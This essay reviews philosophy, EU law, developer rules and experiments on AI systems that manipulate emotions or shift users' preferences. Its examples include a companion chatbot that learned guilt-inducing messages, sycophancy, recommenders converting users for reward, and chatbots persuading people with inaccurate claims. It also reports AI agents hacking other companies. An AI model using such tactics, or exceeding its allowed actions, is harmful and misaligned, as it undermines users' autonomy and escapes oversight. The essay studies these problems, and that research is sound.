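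This test works well for algorithms, but it may count too much as manipulation elsewhere. Babies presumably cry as they do partly because crying makes adults respond before they have thought about it, yet it would be odd to call newborns manipulative. Klenk's later version raises a similar question because he replaces intention with *function*. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of trapping customers, even if no designer wanted that.

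In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk focuses on the person being influenced, arguing that their behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's rage would still be manipulated. This account avoids the puzzle about machine minds, but it depends on what counts as an injustice. To say that the chatbot manipulated the woman, we would have to show that it, or the company behind it, owed her something it didn't give her, such as a fairer picture of her sister.

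Three versions of one example show why a tactic's origin matters. Leonard, an elderly widower, tells his companion chatbot that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be alone all night. He feels guilty and stays up another hour.

In one version, a fraudster instructed the chatbot to write such messages so that Leonard would grow attached to her invented character before she asked him for money. She is the manipulator, just as she would be if she had written to him herself.

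In another case, a company tested several replies to "goodnight" and kept the one that made people stay longest. Nobody intended to make widowers feel guilty, but the managers read the complaints and kept the message anyway because people were staying longer. By Baron's standard they are manipulating Leonard, since they want his time and are reckless about how they get it.

In the last version, nobody wrote or selected the message. The model picked up the tactic during training that rewarded users' approval, and the developer learns about it from a journalist. If the tactic survived training because it worked on people in this way, then by the Cardiff University test the model manipulates Leonard, but the developer doesn't. The developer may still be to blame for releasing the model without checking for such tactics, as the Cardiff University post argues about companies in general. If the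 developer does nothing after the journalist calls, it is in much the same position as the managers who ignored the complaints.

Leonard's guilt is equally misplaced in each case, because as far as anyone knows nobody is sitting up waiting for him. The cases differ in whom he can blame and in what would have to change to stop the messages.

### Reading emotions accurately

A system might do more harm if it could tell how Leonard felt. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that more accurate emotion recognition would address the problem that systems often misread people, but would create another. Suppose a future system could recognise a particular user's emotions, predict what she does when she has them, and identify what triggers them. If she spends longer on a platform when she is angry, the system could raise her screen time by showing her an article like the one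 that angered her last week, then check whether this had worked.

Farina argues that suitably designed AI systems can restrict people's autonomy by manipulating their emotions. On this view, emotions influence how people deliberate, either because moral judgments are emotions or because emotions make people's values vivid to them. Manipulating emotions can therefore interfere with deliberation, which is what justifies us in calling people autonomous. Farina claims only that this is possible for some people some of the time, which is hard to deny.

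Accurate emotion recognition becomes dangerous when it is combined with a goal such as increasing screen time. Accuracy can also help people. A good nurse notices that a patient is frightened and explains the operation again, and Farina accepts that some people would welcome a system that warned them when their anger was rising. A system designed to increase screen time would offer the nurse's explanation only if it kept the patient online, and better recognition would make the system more efficient at keeping her there. Systems can also exploit emotions without recognizing them accurately, because a feed can learn which videos keep an angry person watching without representing her anger at all.

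### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Paragraph 1(a) covers manipulation and 1(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Each ban applies only if all of its elements are present.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
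| **Distortion of behaviour** | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour |
| **Harm** | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely |

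The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on them, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. A later listing of the guidelines, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), gives the date 29 July.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes Article 5(1)(a) as aimed at AI that manipulates people without their noticing, which is close to the hidden-influence theory. It adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so a tactic that a model learned in training could be banned despite the word "purposefully" in the provision.

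For 1(b), Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) gives examples from the guidelines, including a game that monitors children and gives them personalised rewards in addictive loops, and a system that targets older people with deceptive offers. Leonard might qualify because of his age. Tomas's loneliness and Ines's grief are not listed, and would count only if a court treated them as a "social situation".

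A slow change in someone's desires is hard to bring under 1(a). The Act's preamble says that harm may accumulate over time, but lawyers would still need to identify a decision. Suppose the woman stopped phoning her sister in March. By then she no longer wanted to phone, but she knew everything relevant about the choice, so her ability to make an informed decision looks intact.

They would also have to show that she would have decided differently without the chatbot, which is difficult because sisters could fall out anyway. A study of thousands of users might show that a flattering model damages relationships on average, but not that it damaged hers. She would also testify that she was happier. Financial harm, such as an emptied bank account, would be much easier to prove.

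The Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported what it called the first test of the Act's enforcement, which did not concern manipulation. The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Amendments that came into force in July added further bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

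Two other duties may matter more for gradual influence. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots must now identify themselves as automated. This protects people from one kind of deception, but Tomas already knows he is talking to a chatbot. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale "harmful manipulation". The second duty looks more promising, because a developer can measure how a model affects users overall without proving what it did to any one of them.

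### What developers tell their models

The constitution that the AI developer Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to influence people with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. The constitution also offers a rule of thumb: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

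These rules draw on several of the philosophical theories. They would permit the flood warden's speech and forbid the message that kept Leonard up. The rule of thumb is less reliable, because Janice's father would have been comfortable disclosing his methods, and a model that had learned to flatter might fail to detect its own flattery.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus on whose purposes the model serves. They prohibit the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule doesn't obviously cover a model that takes a woman's side against her sister because people tend to like agreement, since such a model may have no agenda. OpenAI addresses that problem with a separate rule against sycophancy. Anthropic's wording applies more directly, because a one-sided account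 of the sister is inaccurate whether or not the model has any purpose in giving it.

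## Judging a system that changes the preferences it serves

A developer who forbids a system to manipulate people still has to give it an objective, which is usually to satisfy its users' preferences. The system can do that by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to supply.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies typically design the algorithms behind social media feeds to maximise clicks. Russell argued that such an algorithm would get more clicks by changing a user's preferences to make her more predictable than by learning what she likes and showing her that. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more extreme. This can happen without anyone intending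 it, because the algorithm repeats whatever has raised the number of clicks, whether it did so by improving the content or by changing the user.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences to make them more predictable, but doubts that existing ones did. The writer expected any gain from doing so to be too small to distinguish from noise. Showing someone a YouTube channel she goes on to follow also makes her clicks easier to predict, without necessarily changing what she wants.

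According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies have largely stopped using people's ratings of content, because past behaviour predicts clicks better. This makes it harder to see when users dislike what they keep clicking on, since ratings were one of the few ways they could report it. But even if we could measure perfectly how people change, we couldn't tell from that alone which changes are bad.

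### A model in which wants can change

Engineers usually represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action a system might take in each state of the world. In the standard framework, a Markov decision process, the system's actions move the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and the reward function never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

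In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function. They write the probability of the next world state and cognitive state as T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action *a* can change both the world, *s*, and the person, θ.

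The total reward is still a sum over time, but calculating it requires deciding which θ to use to evaluate each step. This decision doesn't matter if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* when no such policy exists.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. The original Bob rates the first exposure at minus 100, and the new Bob rates each later one at plus 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

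The numbers don't establish that the influence is bad for Bob, though most people will think it obviously is. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, the system might make a reluctant boy take piano lessons, which he hates at first and then loves. Any reason to judge Bob's case worse than the boy's has to come from outside the model.

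### Ana's ten evenings

How we judge such a system can depend on whether we use the person's old preferences or their new ones. In an invented example, a system chooses what Ana watches over ten evenings. She likes slow films and, if the system leaves her tastes alone, rates each evening 6. The system could instead shift her tastes towards short clips. The first two evenings would be awkward, and she would rate them 4 by both her old tastes and her new ones. She would rate each of the other eight 9 by her new tastes but only 3 by her old ones. By her new tastes, she would rate an evening of slow films 2.

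| Whose wants count | Ten evenings with the shift | Ten evenings without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Those she has at the time** | 4 + 4 + (8 × 9) = 80 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| **Her old wants throughout** | 4 + 4 + (8 × 3) = 32 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| **Her new wants throughout** | 4 + 4 + (8 × 9) = 80 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

The shift comes out ahead in two of the three rows, but these aren't independent support for it, because both rely on the wants the system produced. The comparison in the first row also holds only if a 9 from the new Ana means as much as a 9 from the old one. If short clips have only made her rate more generously, the lead of 80 to 60 may not be real. The other two rows avoid this problem because each uses the same wants to rate both options.

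The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. The shift lowers Ana's rating by 2 points on each of the first two evenings and raises it by 3 on every evening after that. Over three evenings, her ratings total 17 with the shift and 18 without it, so a system that adds up the ratings she gives at the time would leave her alone. Over four, they total 26 with the shift and 24 without it, so the system would shift her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

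Optimizing a system only for short-term results doesn't prevent all bad influence, because some of it improves those results. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system optimized only for immediate clicks will choose it, unlike one optimized over a longer period. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which wants should count. Here they are applied to Ana.

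| Standard | Result for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time:** each evening by the wants she has that evening | Shift her, 80 to 60 | It pays to make people easier to please |
| **Final:** every evening by the wants she ends up with | Shift her, 80 to 60 | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| **Initial:** every evening by the wants she started with | Leave her, 60 to 32 | It can lock her into those wants |
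| **Natural shifts:** by the wants she would have had without the system | Leave her, 60 to 32 | The system can't help her want better things than she would have anyway |
| **Constrained real-time:** real-time ratings, but her wants must develop as they would have without the system | Leave her, because any shift is ruled out | There may be little the system can do |
| **Myopic:** each evening by itself | Leave her, 6 to 4 on the first evening | It misses long-term costs, such as those of clickbait |
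| **Privileged:** by one set of wants chosen as correct | Depends on the set chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| **ParetoUD:** every set of wants must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Leave her, because her old wants rate the shift 32 and doing nothing 60 | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under the final standard, the unshifted evenings score 60 rather than 20, because if nobody shifts Ana, she still has her old wants at the end. The shifted Ana would give the films 20 if asked how they would have been.

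Some of these standards resemble existing practice. Recommenders that learn from clicks over time come close to the real-time standard. Language models trained on people's ratings of their answers come close to the final one, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain sycophancy.

The initial standard can reward a system for holding users to their old wants, even though it gives the system nothing to gain by creating new ones that will never count. Suppose Ana had already switched to clips before she got the system. Her initial wants would then be for clips, and if she began to drift back towards films, the system would do best by steering her back to clips. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and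 keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them.

Judging a system by people's initial preferences can even favor actions that make them lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there by this standard, even though he will hate it once he is a poet. His misery doesn't count because the assistant is judged only by what he wanted at the start.

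In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should fit each user more closely, but lists psychological manipulation and this kind of lock-in among the risks. As a safeguard, Gârbacea proposes letting models adapt to individuals only within safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules may well stop a model from encouraging Charlie's worst habits, but they would probably do nothing for Ana, since short clips aren't unsafe.

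ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows some influence, such as a tutor that every version of a student would prefer to having no tutor. But doing nothing always passes the test, because the test requires only that every version of the person consider an option at least as good as doing nothing. When a person's old and new wants conflict sharply, doing nothing may be the only option that passes.

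They conclude that every standard either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their simple examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose wants should count.

### Penalising change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change people before it is deployed, and penalising it for straying too far from changes that its designers consider safe. The main example of a safe change is how a person's tastes would develop if she saw random recommendations. The penalty depends on how much more the items appeal to her changed tastes than to the tastes she would otherwise have had. Ana's ten evenings rate 80 by her new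 wants and 32 by the wants she would have kept, so the penalty is 48. Subtracting it in full reduces the shift's score to 32, well below 60.

Carroll and colleagues tested this method on simulated users. By their measure, a far-sighted recommender scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The simulation shows that the method can detect and reduce preference shifts when people change roughly as modeled. But no list of safe changes is complete, so the penalty will also discourage changes that are harmless or welcome.

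A more basic objection is that there is no neutral baseline. In the simulation, even random recommendations moved people's tastes, towards the opposite end of the scale from the other recommenders. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but that this way of defining a natural shift is not good enough. Ana's tastes would also depend on what her friends watched and which service she used instead.

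Conversation makes the baseline even harder to choose. The woman whose chatbot took her side against her sister might otherwise have talked to nobody, to a different chatbot, or to a friend who asked what the sister would say. The chatbot's influence looks modest compared with brooding alone and large compared with talking to the friend. Carroll and colleagues admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution where it is hardest to define. A baseline can still help estimate how much a system changed someone, but it can't show that the change was bad, because a baseline such as a random feed isn't a standard for how tastes ought to develop.

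### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to make sure a system gains nothing by changing people. Ashton and Franklin describe a version by Tom Everitt and colleagues, in which a recommender serves the preferences a user would have had if she had never encountered it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues instead prevent an algorithm from using changes in the user as a means to its goal. If Ana's system received only 3 points for an evening of clips, no matter how much she had come to enjoy them, cultivating the taste would not raise its score.

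But a system can change people without any incentive to do so. If it showed Ana clips because it had run out of good films, she might still acquire a taste for clips. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender also drew people's preferences towards one spot, though less than the far-sighted one did.

Some people also use a system because they want it to change them. Someone who asks a therapy chatbot to help her stop craving her ex-husband's approval would be badly served by one that treated the craving as fixed.

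### Asking for consent to change

Ashton and Franklin object that these methods ignore how people feel about their preferences changing. They recommend finding out users' *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, which are close to what philosophers call second-order desires. A person may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. If a recommender gradually got her to like mushrooms, it would be causing a preference shift that she welcomed.

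People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by reading but object to acquiring it through advertising. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender that understood its effects could ask users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn audiences about content. It could also tell users what it thinks they like and let them correct it. If Ana had watched clips for a week only because she was ill, she could say so.

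This respects Ana's judgment better than a penalty does, but it requires the system to predict how a recommendation will affect her, and one evening of clips may have almost no effect. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences first and then get permission for the rest. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

Even honest consent may be less informed than it looks. *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul 2014), the opening chapter of the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, describes a case in which you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you try it. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you don't know what it is like to be a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question either,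 because they now have vampires' preferences.

Paul thinks many real choices resemble this one, such as having a first child or, for someone born deaf, getting a cochlear implant. A person who relied on statistics about how such choices usually turn out would leave out what the life would be like for her. Paul proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, calls this surprising, since it seems people can have perfectly rational grounds for declining to become vampires.

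A shift from films to clips is a much smaller change, since Ana has seen clips before. Paul's argument applies more to someone deciding whether to start a relationship with an AI companion, who may have only the word of people already devoted to their own companions. That person might reasonably start the relationship to find out who they would become, but they can make that choice only if somebody tells them that the relationship may change what they want.

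### Weighing one's past and future selves

Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people, for example by listing healthy meals first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off for it afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein later saw a flaw in this test. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting. He bonds with the child and is delighted, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his values.

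Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In his summary of *Choosing for changing selves*, the book he wrote afterwards, he says he should treat himself as a collective of different selves with different values. His present self has to choose on behalf of them all, by giving each self a weight and adding up the weighted values.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man now values being a parent at 8 and being childless at 12. If he adopts, he will value being a parent at 128. He gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, so parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, against 12 for staying childless. In another example, he now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but if he adopts, these values will fall to 12 and 8. He would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, but it scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, against 120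 for staying childless. So how much he values the life he gets matters, as well as which option he prefers at each time.

Pettigrew concludes that a nudge is legitimate only if these weighted totals favour it both before and after. Suppose Ana too gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self she is at the time. Beforehand, the shift comes to (¾ × 32) + (¼ × 80) = 44, which is less than 60. Afterwards, it comes to (¼ × 32) + (¾ × 80) = 68, which is more than 60. The shift fails Pettigrew's test because the earlier Ana would refuse it.

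The result depends heavily on the weights. The earlier Ana would accept the shift if she gave her old wants less than five twelfths of the weight. If the designers subtract only a fraction of the penalty for changing her, the penalty stops working when that fraction falls below the same five twelfths. Designers who choose the size of the penalty are therefore in effect deciding how much the old Ana counts. If they gave each evening's Ana an equal vote, and her old wants lasted for the first two evenings out of ten, the new Ana would have eight of the ten votes, so a system could win approval by changing people early.

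Pettigrew replies that the weights must be the person's own. If she hasn't settled on any, the nudger needs strong evidence of which weights she would choose. A person also needn't give any weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, which might excuse Bob from considering the conspiracy theorist he could become.

The theory still has an awkward result. With the weights in the first example, the government could legitimately nudge the man into adopting, the kind of nudge that made Paul and Sunstein doubt the original test. Pettigrew accepts this, but he rejects nudges that set people's goals when nothing shows that they would have chosen those goals themselves. He objects that such nudges let a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, shape what those people want. A company whose chatbot millions of people confide in every day may well have that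 kind of power.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ana's totals would be the same whether she had asked the system to get her interested in clips or it had done so without her knowledge. Ammann (2023) argues in *The Value Change Problem* that the difference matters. In this view, people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

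On this view, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. Take a man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something. He listens carefully for weeks, goes to concerts, and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz just as much because she has joined a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. He directed the change and could have slowed or stopped it at any time, while she had little control over hers. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video feed kept recommending it falls between these two cases. Nobody forced them to change, but they didn't set out to, and the feed may have made it harder for them to stop and think.

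This standard doesn't require choosing between Ana's old wants and her new ones. It also explains what is wrong with lock-in. A system that kept serving her 2026 tastes for twenty years might satisfy her every evening while making her less likely to discover anything else.

However, the ability to turn back can't be a strict requirement. Nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent, but that doesn't make the change illegitimate. The ability can also fade without anyone removing it. Ana could open the settings and ask for films again at any time, but after a year of clips, a slow two-hour film may seem unbearable. To apply the standard, a developer would have to check whether people like her do turn back when they have reason to, as well as whether the setting exists.

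### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine several of these remedies. They argue that any system people interact with makes some actions easier and others harder, which affects what people come to want. In their view, such systems are "never neutral", so developers should aim to govern this influence rather than eliminate it.

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and values. A system should try to improve a person's wellbeing over time, subject to five constraints. It should not set these four kinds of preference against one another, and the person should be able to endorse the result when she looks back. It should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences relative to a baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure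 what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first constraint adds some protection because Ana's nightly ratings measure only her momentary wants. If she thinks of herself as someone who loves cinema, the new taste may conflict with that even on evenings she rates 9. Her endorsement in hindsight adds much less, because by then she prefers the clips by 80 to 20. No one has told her anything false either, so most of the protection comes from the limit on how much the system may change her.

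That limit needs a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran let vary with the setting. For example, they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, which seems more sensible than comparing it with no teaching at all. By the same reasoning, a good friend could be the baseline for a chatbot that people confide in. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's preferences were already becoming harmful, as in addiction.

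Kanwal and Tran's way of calculating the limit causes another problem. At every step, they add the distance between the person's preferences and what those preferences would have been under the baseline, and the total must stay within a fixed budget. Suppose a system introduces a man to jazz and he loves it for life. Each day he still loves it adds to the total, so over a long enough period even a small and welcome change would exceed the budget. They also set a limit meant to control speed, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at any one moment. A lasting love of jazz could stay under that cap whether it developed over years or overnight.

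Kanwal and Tran offer their proposal as a starting point and leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budget should be. These choices determine whether the system must leave Ana with her films or, given a large enough budget, is allowed to turn her into someone who can't sit through them.

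## How far AI systems can change emotions and wants

Ana and her ten evenings are invented, and the mathematics shows only what a system would gain by changing her. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems can change people this way. Researchers can easily ask people whether they agree with a statement, or watch whether they sign a petition. Feelings are harder to study because they pass quickly, and desires are harder because people can have them for years without acting on them. Most experiments therefore measure beliefs or behaviour. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars that promote sustainable behaviour, notes that the effects of persuasive AI on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

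### Emotions in social media feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends who aren't talking to each other (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

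People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small, so detecting it required an enormous sample.

The experiment also inferred feelings from word counts. The software looked for words on a list, so it would have classed "I'm not happy" as positive. A woman who sees less good news from her friends might say less about her own holiday out of tact, without feeling sadder.

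Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to take part, but Kramer and his colleagues argued that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow those rules, and let the paper stand. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. The fact that the effect was small doesn't answer this objection, since Facebook didn't know how large it would be before running the experiment.

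In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostility, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Short surveys among the posts asked participants how they felt.

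The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these changes relative to people with unaltered feeds, all on 100-point scales:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Anger while scrolling** | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| **Sadness while scrolling** | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| **Warmth towards the other party while scrolling** | +3.2 | −2.6 |
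| **Warmth towards the other party after the experiment** | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Calm and excitement didn't change. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the final survey, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that these effects were short-lived. But the final survey asked people to rate how often they had felt each emotion over the week, using a five-point scale that may have been too coarse to detect a difference of this size.

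The change in warmth matters more to the question of engineered feelings, because coldness towards a political party is a standing attitude. Piccardi and colleagues report that a week of altered posts moved it by about as much as American attitudes had shifted in three years. The last measurement came the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the change lasted. About three quarters of the participants reported no effect on their experience of X. The researchers also found no significant change in time spent there or how often people shared posts, so a company that watched only those measures could have made its users angrier without noticing.

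### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots have much larger effects on opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement with a policy by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

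The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that relied more on psychology did worse than that basic instruction. One recast the issue in terms of the participant's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, drew out people's own experiences. Personalisation added only 0.4 points, even though some models knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

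This would be more reassuring if the models' claims were reliable, because a person can weigh facts and reject them. But the most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

People also seem bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. If Noggle is right that manipulators induce mistakes, a chatbot can manipulate people using only plausible-looking claims.

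The same trials compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and stood to win up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The models were told to provide information, so these trials didn't measure how well an AI would have done by working on people's feelings.

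Agreeing that Britain should build more council housing partly means wanting it to, so some of these conversations may have changed desires as well as beliefs. If so, most of the change wore off. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

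### From agreeing to acting

How much a chatbot changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about something neutral. But the versions of the chatbot that most changed people's support for a petition did not get the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects.

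The second study compared eight strategies. In the one that was openly emotional, the model was told to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice. In others, it got people to plan when and how they would act, led them through a series of growing commitments, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Participants' reports suggest that the strategies broadly produced the intended states, so the models apparently could stir emotion when told to.

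But stirring emotion gave no special advantage. Every strategy raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. Combining them all worked best, followed by planning and then growing commitments. Providing facts about the issue, which had been among the best ways to change attitudes, had the smallest effect.

The chatbot increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. This suggests that it often got people to act on a want they already had. A man who has long meant to do something about the treatment of pigs may sign after a seven-minute conversation without caring about pigs any more than before. Anyone who measured only his behaviour might conclude that the chatbot had given him a new desire.

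In the trials against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the share people gave by 21.3 percentage points, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither conversation detectably affected how much they gave. If the AI left people with a lasting wish to help the charity, that wish was too weak to detect even when helping cost only pennies.

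### Steering people's choices

Other trials gave the AI a hidden aim that might conflict with the user's interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people make financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had secret instructions to influence the decision. People who used these were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options than people who used a neutral assistant. "Preferences" here means which of the available options people favoured, so someone who moved towards a bad one may have wanted the same thing as before and misjudged how to get it.

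In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test its model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert instruction to favour one side. In half of those conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive.

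In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the additional manipulation usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Both versions often influenced people more than the cards did, most clearly in the savings task, where more people who had talked to the model staked some of their bonus on the investment. In the supplement task, however, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference.

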